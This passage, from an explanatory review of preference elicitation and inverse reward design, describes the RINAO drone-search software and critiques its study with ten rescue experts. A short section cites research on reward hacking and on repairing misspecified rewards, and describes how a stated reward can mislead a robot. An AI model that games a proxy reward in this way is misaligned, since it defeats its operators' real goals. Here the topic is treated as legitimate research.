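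Those figures depend on a lot of computation between questions. To reply within a second, the program compared fewer than 5 percent of the plans that could turn out to be best. During the ten seconds a caregiver might take to answer each question, it replaced plans that earlier answers had ruled out. Without this updating, the program needed almost 35 questions to reach the 20 percent level, and the loss then stalled at about 18 percent. The answers were simulated too, so the experiment does not show whether caregivers could give them.

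Twelve numbers would not be enough if every cell of a map had its own unknown reward. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) extend their approach to rewards that are sums of separate parts, like the operator's reward for trails and valleys.

### Demonstrations as answers

IRL can fit into the same framework. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats watching someone act as one more way of eliciting preferences. Its method is a form of Bayesian IRL that adds a second prior over how consistently the person picks good actions, which is the role of β. It draws 10,000 samples to estimate which combinations of rewards and consistency best explain the behaviour.

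Estimating the person's consistency lets the learner do better than the person it watches. In random mazes and other random environments, the simulated demonstrators often chose poor actions, but the policy computed from the inferred rewards consistently scored higher than they did on their own reward functions. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's version of IRL, the learner cannot choose what it observes and sees only how the person acts in the situations that happen to arise.

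### Three meanings of "priority"

Someone who states priorities in words may mean a set of weights, a rank order or a strict order, and which one they mean can change where the drone flies.

When priorities are stated as weights, enough of one good thing can make up for the lack of another. In the course slides *CSC2534 Lecture3*, Boutilier (2014) gives the example of a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.2 on colour, 0.3 on the number of doors and 0.5 on power. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 0.85, while a blue four-door with 350 horsepower scores 0.88 because its extra power outweighs the buyer's preference for red and for two doors.

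A rank order shows that trails matter more than streams, but not how much more. Weng and Zanuttini's *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* presents a planning method for rewards known only by their order, which relies on a human tutor to help compare sequences of rewards.

In a strict (lexicographic) order, a lower aim counts only when the options tie on every higher one. A dictionary orders words this way, since the second letter matters only between words that have the same first letter.

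Suppose the operator says "trails first, streams second" and the drone has three possible flight plans. Some trails run beside streams, so one pass can cover both.

| Plan | Trail covered | Stream covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 km | 0 km |
| B | 9 km | 8 km |
| C | 4 km | 10 km |

- If the operator means weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the plans score 6, 8.6 and 6.4, and the drone flies B.
- If they mean a strict order, the drone flies A, giving up 8 km of stream for 1 km of trail.
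- If they mean only a rank order, the learner can rule out C, because B beats it whenever trails matter at least as much as streams. Plan A beats B only if the trail weight is more than eight times the stream weight, and the ranking doesn't settle that. Choosing the smallest worst-case loss gives B, which loses at most 1 point if the weights add up to 1, while A could lose 3.5.

Few people would insist on the strict order over a difference of one metre. In *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) add a margin within which differences don't count, and learn the ordered aims from a person's choices. In their model, with a consistency of 3 (their equivalent of β) and a margin of 2 km, the operator usually treats A and B as tied on trails and picks B 95 percent of the time. With a margin of half a kilometre, the operator picks B only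 18 percent of the time.

Hüyük and colleagues cite many studies in which people reason lexicographically, and some instructions make sense only as lexicographic priorities. With a north-valley weight of −3, the drone would cross a valley cell to reach two extra trail cells, since it would gain 4 points and lose 3. But an operator who wants the valley kept clear for another team's helicopter would not want the drone to cross it for any number of trail cells.

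A ranking is quick to give but contains little information. Six features have 720 possible orders, so a complete ranking carries at most 9.5 bits, while determining all six weights to within 0.1 takes roughly 40 bits.

### Why a stated reward is only evidence

Even someone who writes down exact weights usually has a particular situation in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive into it.

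Inverse reward design treats the written weights as evidence about the true ones. It assumes that people tend to write weights that produce good behaviour in the setting they are thinking of:

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(v, M))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The vector v holds the weights the person wrote, w holds the true weights, and M is the setting they had in mind. The term φ(v, M) gives the feature totals the robot would collect in that setting if it followed v, and w·φ(v, M) is how much the person would truly value that behaviour. The learner then applies Bayes' rule to get probabilities for w.

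Suppose the operator looks at a map of the south valley and writes "trails 2, everything else 0". A literal learner sets the north-valley weight to 0. If the drone later has to choose between the slope flight and the north-valley flight, it scores them 4.34 and 5.42 and takes the north-valley flight. Every flight on the operator's map has a north-valley total of zero, so under inverse reward design the written weights fit any north-valley weight equally well. If the prior runs from −10 to 10, the north-valley flight could score as low as −3.58, so a cautious planner takes the slope flight.

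The exact probabilities are slow to compute, because the learner has to work out what the robot would have done under every reward function the person might have written. In an approximation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the learner finds the best behaviour under the written weights, pretends that the person demonstrated it β times, and runs maximum-entropy IRL. Because this turns the written weights into demonstrations, it inherits the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

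"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on grid maps that had no lava during design and 5 percent lava afterwards. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava. The robot using inverse reward design mostly avoided it by planning for the worst reward weights it still considered possible. The reward designers were simulated.

The learner can also ask about preferences the person forgot to state. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her shopping program until it buys the right ticket, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that it ignores whether a flight is overnight. The method asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the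 second, so the learner can infer that she would pay more than $2 to avoid an overnight flight. In simulations with 20 features, the answers to as few as five small questions of this kind predicted good choices in new situations better than a single full reward function did.

### When the list lacks a feature

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless some set of weights comes close to the true reward function. The hiker map has no cliff feature, so it may not meet that condition. The learner has no way to represent cliffs, so it isn't uncertain about them the way it was about the north valley.

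Raw measurements can help a robot avoid a hazard it has no feature for. In one version of the lava test, the robot had no lava feature but received 50 sensor readings for each cell. Lava produced unusual readings, and the robot usually avoided it. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into grass, dirt or target, because it labelled some lava cells as targets. Public map data resembles the classified version, because someone has already chosen the categories.

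Caution can also be the wrong response to something unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids unknown lava will also avoid an unknown pot of gold. A rescue drone that noticed odd readings near a cliff would stay away, even though the hiker might be at the bottom.

Stated rewards can go wrong in other ways. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats an earlier classification into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. In the hiker search, setting the valley penalty too small is a misweighting error. Using closeness to trails as a stand-in for where hikers go is an ontological error, and scoring only the first hour of the search is a scope error. Threshold questions about the listed weights can correct misweighting but not the other two errors.

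*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses behaviour instead. A robot trains on the written reward function, and a person compares its paths with those of a reference policy. The method then changes the reward only for moves that the written version had scored too high. The person doesn't have to name what the reward function was missing, but must be able to recognise a bad path.

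Comparisons can also reveal that a feature is missing, even if they can't identify it. Suppose two flights have identical totals for every listed feature, but only one passes the cliffs. The noisy-choice formula then gives each flight a 50 percent chance, whatever the weights and β are. If the operator picks the cliff flight on ten out of ten maps like this, the formula gives that result a 1 in 1,024 chance. A learner that checks for such patterns would have good reason to ask the operator which feature is missing from the list.

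## A system that turns points, regions and priorities into a reward

An operator who knows that the map has no cliff feature can add one by drawing it. RINAO (Responsive Interface for iNtuitive Aircraft Operation), the drone software that Ray and colleagues published in March 2026, is built around this kind of input. The operator enters points, regions and priorities on a tablet, and the software computes a reward for every cell of the search area.

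### Where RINAO came from

RINAO follows several years of work at the University of Colorado Boulder on drones that take information from people. The early systems used this information to locate a target, not to learn what the operator wanted. In *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (Burks, Loefgren and colleagues, 2018), a robot searched indoors for a moving target and asked a human partner for observations in everyday language.

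*HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) moved the task to a simulated landscape. People watched camera feeds, drew areas on a map, named them, and sent reports such as "the target is inside the mountains". The drone could also ask them questions. With 36 participants, the drone caught the target in 97 percent of runs when people could both volunteer reports and answer questions, and in fewer than half when it worked alone.

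People could tell the HARPS drone where the target was, but not where they wanted the drone to go. One participant knowingly sent a false report to steer it away from a town it kept drifting towards. Many participants who did badly had also been trying to direct it.

The group's next system, described in *User Preference Elicitation for Unmanned Aircraft System Collaborative Search* (Ray, Conlon and colleagues, 2022), picks out points in aerial images and asks the operator which ones the drone should visit. In *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023), the operator chooses the points instead, and adds regions and priorities. Five rescuers marked up paper maps, and the researchers later entered the marks into the software. RINAO keeps most of the 2023 model and adds a working interface, more complex shapes and an allowance for mistakes.

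### What the operator enters

The interface is a web page with a topographic map. It accepts three kinds of stated priority:

- Reference points are blue for places to visit and red for places to avoid.
- Feature priorities come from a list of the six map features, such as trails and tree cover. The operator can also prioritise any area they have drawn.
- Region statements refer to a polygon that the operator draws and names. Menus supply the rest of the sentence, so the operator picks "Go" or "Don't go", then a relation such as "inside", "near" or "west of", then the area. The result might be "Go west of the field".

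The operator draws no-fly areas with a separate tool, and the software converts them into a prioritised "Go outside" statement. When the operator presses "save", the software calculates the rewards and shows them as magenta circles, with larger circles for higher values. The operator can then change the inputs and save again. The software recalculates the rewards from scratch each time, because what matters can change suddenly during a search.

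In the hiker search, the operator might prioritise trails, outline the south valley with "Go inside", and mark the north valley as a no-fly area.

### From a map to features

For each map feature, the software measures the distance d from a cell to the nearest example and converts it into closeness:

closeness = exp(−d / cell width)

With 100-metre cells, closeness is 1 on a trail, 0.37 at 100 metres, 0.14 at 200 metres and 0.05 at 300 metres. The operator can change the cell width, which also changes what counts as close. With 50-metre cells, a spot 100 metres from a trail has a closeness of 0.14 instead of 0.37.

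Region statements need a different calculation because "west of the field" has no sharp edge. RINAO uses a softmax model, which gives a place a score for each of several classes and converts the scores into probabilities using the noisy-choice formula with β = 1.

Suppose the field is a square four cells wide, with its sides facing north, south, east and west. The "inside" class always scores 0. The "west" class scores the number of cells by which a place lies beyond the western edge, which is negative for places east of that edge. The other three sides work the same way. Along a line running west from the centre of the field, the probabilities are:

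| Place | Inside | West |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the field | 65% | 9% |
| Western edge | 44% | 44% |
| 100 metres beyond the edge | 25% | 68% |
| 300 metres beyond the edge | 5% | 94% |

Multiplying every score by the same number sharpens the change across the boundary without moving it. With scores three times as large, the probability of "west" 100 metres beyond the edge is 95 percent.

This model can be built without collecting examples of how people use "west". Ahmed (2018), in *Data-Free/Data-Sparse Softmax Parameter Estimation with Structured Class Geometries*, shows that its parameters can be calculated directly from the polygon's edges. For a five-sided area, the model has one inside class and five outside classes, with 15 unknown parameters that the edges fully determine. But if three regions meet in a T, no softmax model with three classes can reproduce their borders, however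 much data it learns from, so one region has to be split into two classes. A single convex polygon, one with no inward bends, avoids this problem because each outside class only needs the right border with the inside class.

The classes match the polygon's sides, but the operator chooses from eight compass directions plus "inside", "near" and "outside". The software therefore uses random sampling to estimate how well each class fits each label. If four-fifths of the west class fitted "west", and no other class fitted it at all, the place 300 metres beyond the edge would score 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.75 for "west of the field". That score becomes a new feature of the cell, alongside its closeness to trails and streams.

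HARPS used the same kind of region model, but there the probability described what a person would report if the target were in a given place, while in RINAO it describes how well a place fits an instruction.

Many real areas aren't convex. HARPS simplified one hand-drawn outline from 661 points to four corners, which is reasonable for a rectangular field but not for a winding valley. RINAO accepts polygons with up to 20 corners, splits them into convex pieces, calculates the label's value for each piece and keeps the highest value.

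Taking the highest value works for "inside", since a cell in any piece is inside the valley. It fails for "outside", because a cell in one piece is outside all the others and so has a highest "outside" value close to 1. Cells inside a winding no-fly area would then get about the same value as cells outside it. Ray and colleagues describe no separate rule for this case, though their software presumably has one.

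### From statements to weights

RINAO's reward is linear, with one weight for each map feature and one for each region feature. The software starts with a prior for every weight, in the form of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a best guess and a variance, which measures how uncertain the guess is:

| Weight | Best guess | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Map feature the operator has not prioritised | 0 | 10 |
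| Region statement | 1.5 | 6 |
| Prioritised map feature or area | 6 | 3 |

Ray and colleagues don't say whether the last figure is a variance or a standard deviation, but variance is the usual convention. They also don't explain how "Don't go" changes the prior, though a negative best guess would be the obvious choice.

These numbers already produce a reward map before the operator marks any points. In the hiker search, taking each cell as fully inside or outside the regions, the rewards are:

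| Cell | Trails | Inside south valley | Outside no-fly area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-valley trail | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| South valley, 100 metres from a trail | 2.2 | 1.5 | 6 | 9.7 |
| South valley, far from any trail | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| North-valley trail | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Reference points then adjust the weights. For a cell with reward r, the chance that the operator would mark it "visit" rather than "avoid" is

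p = exp(r) / (1 + exp(r))

This is the noisy-choice formula with two options, one worth r and the other worth 0. RINAO adds an accuracy parameter of 0.9, which assumes that one mark in ten is the opposite of what the operator meant, so the chance of a "visit" mark becomes 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

If we ignore regions, a cell 100 metres from a prioritised trail has a closeness of 0.37, so its reward is 6 × 0.37, or about 2.2. That gives a p of 0.90, and the accuracy parameter lowers the chance of a "visit" mark to 0.82. The chance of a "visit" mark is 0.90 for a cell on the trail, the highest the model allows, and 0.5 for a cell with no features nearby.

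The formula uses only the cell the operator marked, so the software needs no assumption about which other cells they had in mind. A blue point on a south-valley trail gives no information about the north valley. This avoids the false conclusions that a wrong option set can produce, but the software also learns nothing from places the operator looked at and passed over.

### Working out the estimate

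Combining normal priors with this formula gives a posterior that has no simple exact form, so RINAO uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. An optimiser finds the most probable weights, and the curvature of the posterior at that point gives the variance, which is smaller when the peak is sharper.

This calculation can be done by hand with one feature and no accuracy parameter. Suppose the operator has not prioritised streams and marks a single point to visit, which is on a stream. The prior pulls the stream weight w towards 0 with strength w/10, and the mark pulls it up with strength 1 − p. The two pulls are equal at w = 1.63, where p is 0.84 and both are about 0.16. The variance of w falls from 10 to 4.2.

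Four such points give a weight of 2.65 and a variance of 2.9. Each extra point adds less, because a high weight already predicts it. With the accuracy parameter, the two estimates fall slightly, to 1.54 and 2.55.

When a marked cell has several features, the features with more uncertain weights have their weights changed more. Suppose the operator's only other input is "Go inside the south valley", and they mark a stream cell there, far from any trail. The stream weight rises from 0 to 0.65 and the south-valley weight from 1.5 to 1.89. The stream weight rises more because its variance is 10 and the valley's is 6.

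The software can also calculate a variance for each cell's reward, which shows where the estimate is least certain. The interface leaves out the variance to limit how much the operator has to take in.

### Where the saving comes from

Ticking "trails" as a priority takes one tap and sets the trail weight to 6. Without the tick, the operator would have to mark about 240 points on trails to raise the estimate that far, if we ignore the accuracy parameter. The tap provides very little information. The value 6 comes mostly from Ray and colleagues, who decided in advance how much weight a priority should get.

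The map database helps in a similar way. Before the search begins, the software can calculate six closeness values for each of about 3,900 cells, or about 23,400 in all. The operator's input then has to determine only six weights, plus one for each region statement, instead of a separate value for every cell.

RINAO also needs much less computation than IRL because it never plans a route while estimating the weights. Its slowest step is inverting a square matrix with one row per weight, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of weights. With six map features and nine region statements, this step takes on the order of 3,400 operations, compared with about 120 million for one pass of the standard planning solver. Ray and colleagues ran the 2023 version, which used the same approximation, in less than a second on an ordinary laptop.

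Ahmed's paper gives a small example of how built-in knowledge can help a model learn from little data. Sixteen people labelled places as next to, near or far from a landmark, typically giving only 32 labels each. A model with 48 free parameters fitted these labels badly, producing lopsided regions that made no geometric sense. Ahmed then required the model to treat every direction alike, which left four free parameters, and the same labels gave a sensible fit.

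Ray and colleagues tuned the numbers in RINAO's priors by hand, using inputs from the five rescuers in the 2023 study and from further pilot sessions. Counting only the points an operator enters during a search leaves out that data and the work of tuning. The tuning need not be repeated if the same numbers suit other operators and landscapes, but a new kind of mission might need another round.

### When the built-in numbers are wrong

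Strong priors can reduce the effect of what the operator adds later. Suppose the operator in the south valley example has also marked the north valley as a no-fly area. Every cell outside that area now has a bonus of 6, so the stream cell already scores 7.5 and the model assigns a probability close to 1 that the operator would want to visit it. Marking the cell blue then raises the stream weight by 0.005 instead of 0.65.

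The operator is still interested in streams, but the formula can't distinguish allowed cells from interesting ones. Giving cells inside the no-fly area a penalty of 6, instead of giving all the others a bonus, would keep the rewards in the same order and let the blue point have an effect.

The accuracy parameter can also make the software slow to respond to a correction. If the operator prioritises trails and then marks a red point on one, the trail weight would fall from 6 to 3.1 without the parameter, but only to 5.94 with it. This is because the model then gives a higher probability to the operator having tapped the wrong colour than to the trail weight being much lower.

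That is sensible for a single stray tap, but four red points on trails give the posterior two peaks. The one near 0.45 corresponds to the operator meaning the red points, and the one near 5.7 to all four being mistakes. The first is higher, but an optimiser that starts from the prior's best guess of 6 would probably stop at the second. The Laplace approximation describes only the peak where the optimiser stops, so the result would look fairly certain.

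Burks and colleagues used simulated people in HARPS to test how misjudging a person's accuracy affects the software. They varied both the true accuracy and the accuracy the drone assumed, from 30 to 95 percent, with 50 runs for each combination. The assumed accuracy had no clear effect on how often the drone caught the target, though underestimating accuracy did slightly better than overestimating it. This is only weak support for RINAO's choice of 0.9, since the simulated people were reporting where a target was, not what they wanted.

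The database can leave out features that matter to the operator. Of the features RINAO lacked, rescuers in the expert test most often wanted peaks and ridges. Suppose an operator marks ten blue points along a ridge, with a trail 200 metres below it and nothing else nearby. The trail is the only feature that can explain the points, at a closeness of 0.14, so its weight rises from 0 to about 4.1. The ridge cells then score 0.56 and the trail cells score 4.1, so the drone earns more reward on the trail than on the ridge the operator marked.

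Outlining the ridge and adding "Go inside" fixes this. The same ten points then raise the ridge weight from 1.5 to 3.3, while the trail weight reaches only 0.4. The operator has to notice the problem first, which the circles on the map make easier. Every other ridge in the search area still scores nothing for being a ridge until the operator outlines it too. If the database had elevation data, a single tap could cover them all.

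### Why the drone still needs a planner

RINAO's output gives every cell a value, but a drone also needs a route, because the best cells may be scattered across several kilometres and the battery limits how many the drone can reach. The reward map also doesn't encode order, so an operator can't use it to ask for the trails before dark and the streams afterwards. Ray and colleagues list timed instructions as future work.

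The reward alone does not enforce the no-fly area. In the hiker example, the north-valley trail cell has the lowest reward of the four, but that reward is still 6. A planner that only maximizes reward would therefore fly into the valley whenever nothing better was within reach. To keep the valley clear, an operator needs a planner that treats the boundary as a strict priority.

Ray and colleagues' 2023 system keeps the operator's reward map separate from the estimate of where the hiker is. It does this with a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process where the planner can't see the whole state. Here the planner can't see the hiker's position, so it keeps a probability for each place the hiker could be and updates it as the drone searches. The planner earns 1,000 points for finding the hiker and loses 1 for each time step, and the reward map adds to the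 score along the way.

The designers must therefore also decide how much weight the operator's wishes get relative to finding the hiker. If this planner used the RINAO weights from the hiker example, flying over 74 south-valley trail cells would earn as much reward as finding him.

They tested the planner in simulation with the five rescuers' inputs, using 400 runs for each rescuer. They compared it with the kind of simple routine that current drones can follow, which visited the marked points, swept back and forth over the drawn areas, and then swept everything else. The planner found the missing person before the battery ran out in 57.6 percent of runs, compared with 39.1 percent for the routine. The gain ranged from 31 percentage points with one rescuer's inputs to 5 with another's.

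An experienced rescue chief had helped decide where the simulated person was likely to be. The two systems differed in both their planners and their use of the operator's inputs, so the result doesn't show how much the inferred reward contributed.

Aerospace America describes a later version of the group's software in which the operator can let the drone follow the reward map on its own, set a few waypoints and have the software find the best route between them, or take over with a joystick to look at something closely. Ray told the magazine that he wants to add two-way communication next, so that the software can ask what the operator meant. Someone who had marked ten points on a ridge could then say that they were not interested in the trail.

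## A test with search-and-rescue experts

Ray and colleagues tested RINAO with ten public-safety experts and compared its reward estimates with those of maximum-margin IRL, which learns weights by guessing them and correcting them against drawn paths. They report that RINAO's estimates agreed with the experts at least as well as the baseline's did, using about 1.6 percent as much data and an eighth of the computing time. The computing-time result is solid, but the claims about agreement and data depend on how the researchers ran the sessions and what they counted.

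### Ten experts and one search

The experts were between 22 and 79 years old and had 1 to 60 years of experience in public safety, with a median of 13.5. All had basic training, and each had also qualified as a drone pilot or taken a course in managing search-and-rescue incidents. They all worked on the hiker search described earlier, over the same 39 square kilometres. Each expert spent one session alone with a researcher, in this order:

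1. The expert tries out RINAO on a tablet, then hears the scenario.
2. The expert enters points, regions and priorities, looks at the reward map and revises the inputs until satisfied.
3. On a worksheet, the expert writes down the features that matter, then ranks the features on a given list.
4. The expert draws the best flight from each of four launch points.
5. The expert draws more paths that would cover the area in a quick search.
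6. The expert chooses between pairs of ready-made paths and rates 21 places on the map.
7. The expert fills in a usability questionnaire.

The experts used the interface very differently. One entered a single region statement, two priorities and six points to visit. Another entered nine region statements, ten priorities and 190 points. One expert placed points as waypoints from an assumed launch site, while another used them to mark areas that might attract a lost person. RINAO treats every blue point as a sign of interest in the ground below it, so it handles the second use better than the first.

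### How the baseline learned

The baseline had the same six map features as RINAO, plus the regions each expert had drawn. It had no starting belief about which of these mattered, so it learned only from the paths and not from the experts' stated priorities.

IRL needs a planning problem, so Ray and colleagues built one modelled on the video game Pac-Man. The drone starts at a launch point, moves in any of eight directions and collects each cell's reward only on the first visit. A flight ends after 50 cells, and the discount factor is 0.95. An exact solution is infeasible because the planner has to remember every visited cell, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations of a path, mostly the promising ones. They ran the learner separately for each of the four launch points and averaged the resulting weights.

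### Five measures of agreement

Four of the measures come from Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their reward alignment score measures how well a person understands a robot, using the robot's reward function as the truth. Ray and colleagues reversed it to score the software instead. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested the four measures with human participants and found two components behind them. Feature alignment is whether the person and the machine prioritize the same features, and policy alignment is whether they would behave the same way.

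**Free response** uses the features that experts write down in their own words. Let H be the set of features an expert names, together with every pairwise ranking among them, and let R be the same set for the learner. Then

FR = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

which is the number of items the two sets share, divided by the number of different items in either. In Ray and colleagues' example, the expert names trails and streams, with trails first. The learner's order is trails, streams, woods. The shared items are trails, streams and "trails above streams". The learner's set also contains woods, "trails above woods" and "streams above woods", so there are six different items and the score is 3/6 = 0.5.

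**Feature ranking** uses the same formula, but the expert picks from a list of the six map features and their own region statements.

Both scores fall when the learner's list is long. If an expert names three features and the learner ranks eight, the expert's set has 6 items and the learner's has 36. Even if the learner puts those three in the right order, the score is 6/36, or 0.17. Both scores also compare the sizes of weights and ignore their signs, so a learner that inferred a strong dislike of trails would agree perfectly with "trails matter most".

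**Best demonstration** compares the expert's best flight, ξ_H, with the planner's best flight, ξ_R, from the same launch point:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ_R) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ_R)

This is the share of the planner's total reward that the expert's flight would earn. Here R is the learner's reward function, so the score is computed with the function being tested. Sanneman and Shah's version did not have this problem because R was the known true reward function.

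A learner can therefore score well by valuing everything about equally. If the expert's flight earns 20 points and the planner's earns 50, the score is 0.4. Adding 6 points to every cell adds about 111 discounted points to each 50-cell flight and raises the score to 0.81, without changing the learner's preferences among 50-cell flights. RINAO adds a bonus of about this size outside any no-fly area, which could have raised its score for experts who drew such an area.

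**Preference choice** uses 12 pairs of ready-made paths. The expert chooses A, B or "unsure", and the learner counts as unsure if its totals for the two paths are within 1 percent of each other. With q_H for the expert's answers and q_R for the learner's,

PE = |q_H ∩ q_R| / |q_R|

which is the fraction of the learner's answers that match the expert's.

**Location error** is Ray and colleagues' own addition. The expert rates 21 places from −1 (avoid) to 2 (important to visit). The researchers sort the learner's cell rewards into four equal groups and assign them the same four numbers. The error is

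e = Σ (learner's rating − expert's rating)² / variance

summed over the 21 places, where the variance is the learner's uncertainty about the reward at that place. A perfect score is 0.

### The results

| Measure | Perfect score | RINAO | IRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Feature ranking | 1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Best demonstration | 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
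| Preference choice | 1 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Location error | 0 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |
| Computing time | | 1.74 s | 13.97 s | |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

RINAO has the better average on every row, but only the differences in free response and location error are significant. The free-response gap is only 0.01, but it is significant because the signed-rank test Ray and colleagues used measures how consistently the ten differences favour the same method. With ten people and no ties, a p-value of 0.0098 means that one method was better for eight or nine of them. RINAO was therefore slightly better for almost everyone, by an amount that would make no practical difference.

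Running five tests also makes it more likely that one is significant by chance. The strict Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01 here. Free response narrowly passes, but location error does not. The published averages and spreads for location error give a p-value of about 0.03 in the usual two-sided test. The reported 0.02 matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction.

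Ten people are too few to detect anything but a large or very consistent difference, so these results don't show that the two methods are equally good. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample limits how far the results generalise.

Both methods also did badly in absolute terms. They scored 0.57 and 0.49 on preference choice, a difference of about one pair in 12. Picking A or B at random would score about 0.5 against an expert who was never unsure. But these were hard cases, because the researchers had built the pairs around conflicting goals, such as following a trail one way or a stream the other.

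Ray and colleagues think the free-response scores were low partly because the lists were short, averaging 6.3 features, and partly because some experts misunderstood the question. One expert listed footprints, which the map could not show.

The individual flights are more informative than some of the averages. For the expert with 190 points, the baseline's flight followed a trail into an area the expert had closed, while RINAO's explored permitted trails. Another expert gave priority to the lower valley but then drew three paths through the upper one, and both learners sent the drone to the lower valley. The study cannot show whether the paths or the priority better matched what that expert wanted.

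The experts gave RINAO an average of 73 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey on which 68 or more counts as above average. They rated it best on not needing technical support and worst on their confidence in using it. Two experts found it confusing to have several ways to give the same instruction. To keep the drone in the southern valley, for example, some outlined it with "Go inside", while others closed the northern valley or told the drone not to go there. Nobody rated path drawing on the same scale, so the study can't show which kind of input is easier.

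### What the 1.6 percent counts

This comparison measures data in points on the map. For RINAO, Ray and colleagues count the places the expert marked to visit or avoid, and for IRL, the points that make up the drawn paths. They leave out region outlines because both methods used them. They also don't count ticking a priority, although one tick can replace hundreds of points.

The expert who marked 190 points also drew 14 paths, more than anyone else. For the average to be 1.6 percent, the drawn paths must have contained more than 80 points each, while the planner's own flights stop at 50 cells. The number of points in a line probably depends on how finely the drawing application records it. An application that recorded half as many would have doubled RINAO's percentage for the same marks and drawings.

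The same expert took far more actions in RINAO than with the baseline. They made at least 209 separate entries in RINAO, including priorities and region statements, and drew 14 paths for the baseline. Ray and colleagues timed the computer but not the experts. If each point took two seconds, the points alone would take over six minutes, about as long as drawing 14 paths at 27 seconds each. The expert with six points made only nine entries in RINAO and had to draw at least four paths for the baseline, so RINAO may well have been quicker for that person.

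Revisions also take human time, which the count of points does not include. One expert changed the inputs 17 times before being satisfied, and still said they might redo it.

Computing time matters most for people like this. Over 17 revisions, RINAO's calculations would take about 30 seconds and the baseline's about four minutes. RINAO's delay of under two seconds makes it practical to try a change and look at the map, while the baseline's 14-second wait after every change would discourage people from experimenting. Ray and colleagues ran both programs in the same language on a consumer laptop, so the comparison is fair for these two programs, though a different planner could make the baseline faster or slower.

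Their main reply on human effort is that experts found it hard to give paths at all. One said, "It's hard to choose a single flight path that I would follow." Operators adjust their route as they go, because of the terrain and its effect on the aircraft. This is good evidence that drawing paths was awkward for at least one expert, and it fits the idea that a search has many equally good routes. The study would have needed to time the experts to show how much extra time this took.

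### Where the test favoured one side

Every expert used RINAO before drawing a path, and revised their inputs until its reward map looked right to them. Some noticed features on it that they had not known about, such as small streams missing from the ordinary map. By the time they ranked features, drew flights and rated places, they had studied RINAO's estimate but had not seen the baseline's. RINAO's map may have shaped the answers that Ray and colleagues then used to score it. The practice could also have helped the baseline, since the experts knew the area better when they drew their paths.

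The free-response and feature-ranking questions ask for stated priorities, which the experts had just given RINAO. Someone who ticks "trails" and then writes "trails" on a worksheet raises RINAO's score just by being consistent for a few minutes. The baseline had to infer the same ranking from paths. Given RINAO's advantage, its leads of 0.01 and 0.04 are surprisingly small.

The best-demonstration measure seems to favour IRL most, especially if the baseline had already learned from the flights it was scored on. The paper does not state this explicitly, but it calls the paths drawn in step 5 "additional", which suggests that the four best flights in step 4 were also training data. RINAO never used any of these flights.

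If the baseline did train on those flights, its score of 0.38 is very low. A learner that explained a set of paths well would give them nearly as much reward as its own best flights, and so would score close to 1. The cause may be the rough planner, the averaging of four sets of weights, or experts whose flights no combination of these features could explain. The baseline scored lowest with the expert who drew the most paths, so more data did not help it there.

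The baseline, Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, is older than maximum-entropy and Bayesian IRL, which both allow for demonstrators' mistakes. Ray and colleagues correctly present the older method as a standard textbook choice, but the result gives little evidence of how RINAO would compare with the best current way of learning from paths.

Ray and colleagues had tuned RINAO's starting weights on earlier inputs, partly from their 2023 study, while the baseline started with nothing comparable. They acknowledge that RINAO needs hand-tuned numbers, but argue that IRL needs more of them and makes more assumptions about behaviour. That is fair for the planner, where someone had to choose the flight length, the discount and the search settings. But the two methods differed in their starting knowledge and algorithms as well as their inputs, so the test can't show how much of the gap comes from stating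 priorities instead of drawing paths.

RINAO had a clearly visible lead only on location error, which is divided by the variance. This division makes sense in principle, since a confident mistake is worse than an uncertain one. But each learner supplies its own variance, so a more uncertain learner gets a lower error for the same wrong ratings.

The error also depends on the scale of the reward weights. Doubling every weight in a reward function leaves the order of the cells, and therefore the ratings, unchanged, but it quadruples the variance and so cuts the error to a quarter. RINAO's weights often start at 6, with variances between 3 and 10, while Abbeel and Ng's method limits the overall size of the weights to 1. If RINAO's variances were 2.5 times the baseline's, identical ratings would produce the whole reported gap. Ray and colleagues suggest that RINAO did better here because it accounts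 for uncertainty more directly, and that the Sanneman and Shah measures may not capture this. Publishing the errors without dividing by the variance would show whether RINAO's ratings were closer.

### What a fairer test would need

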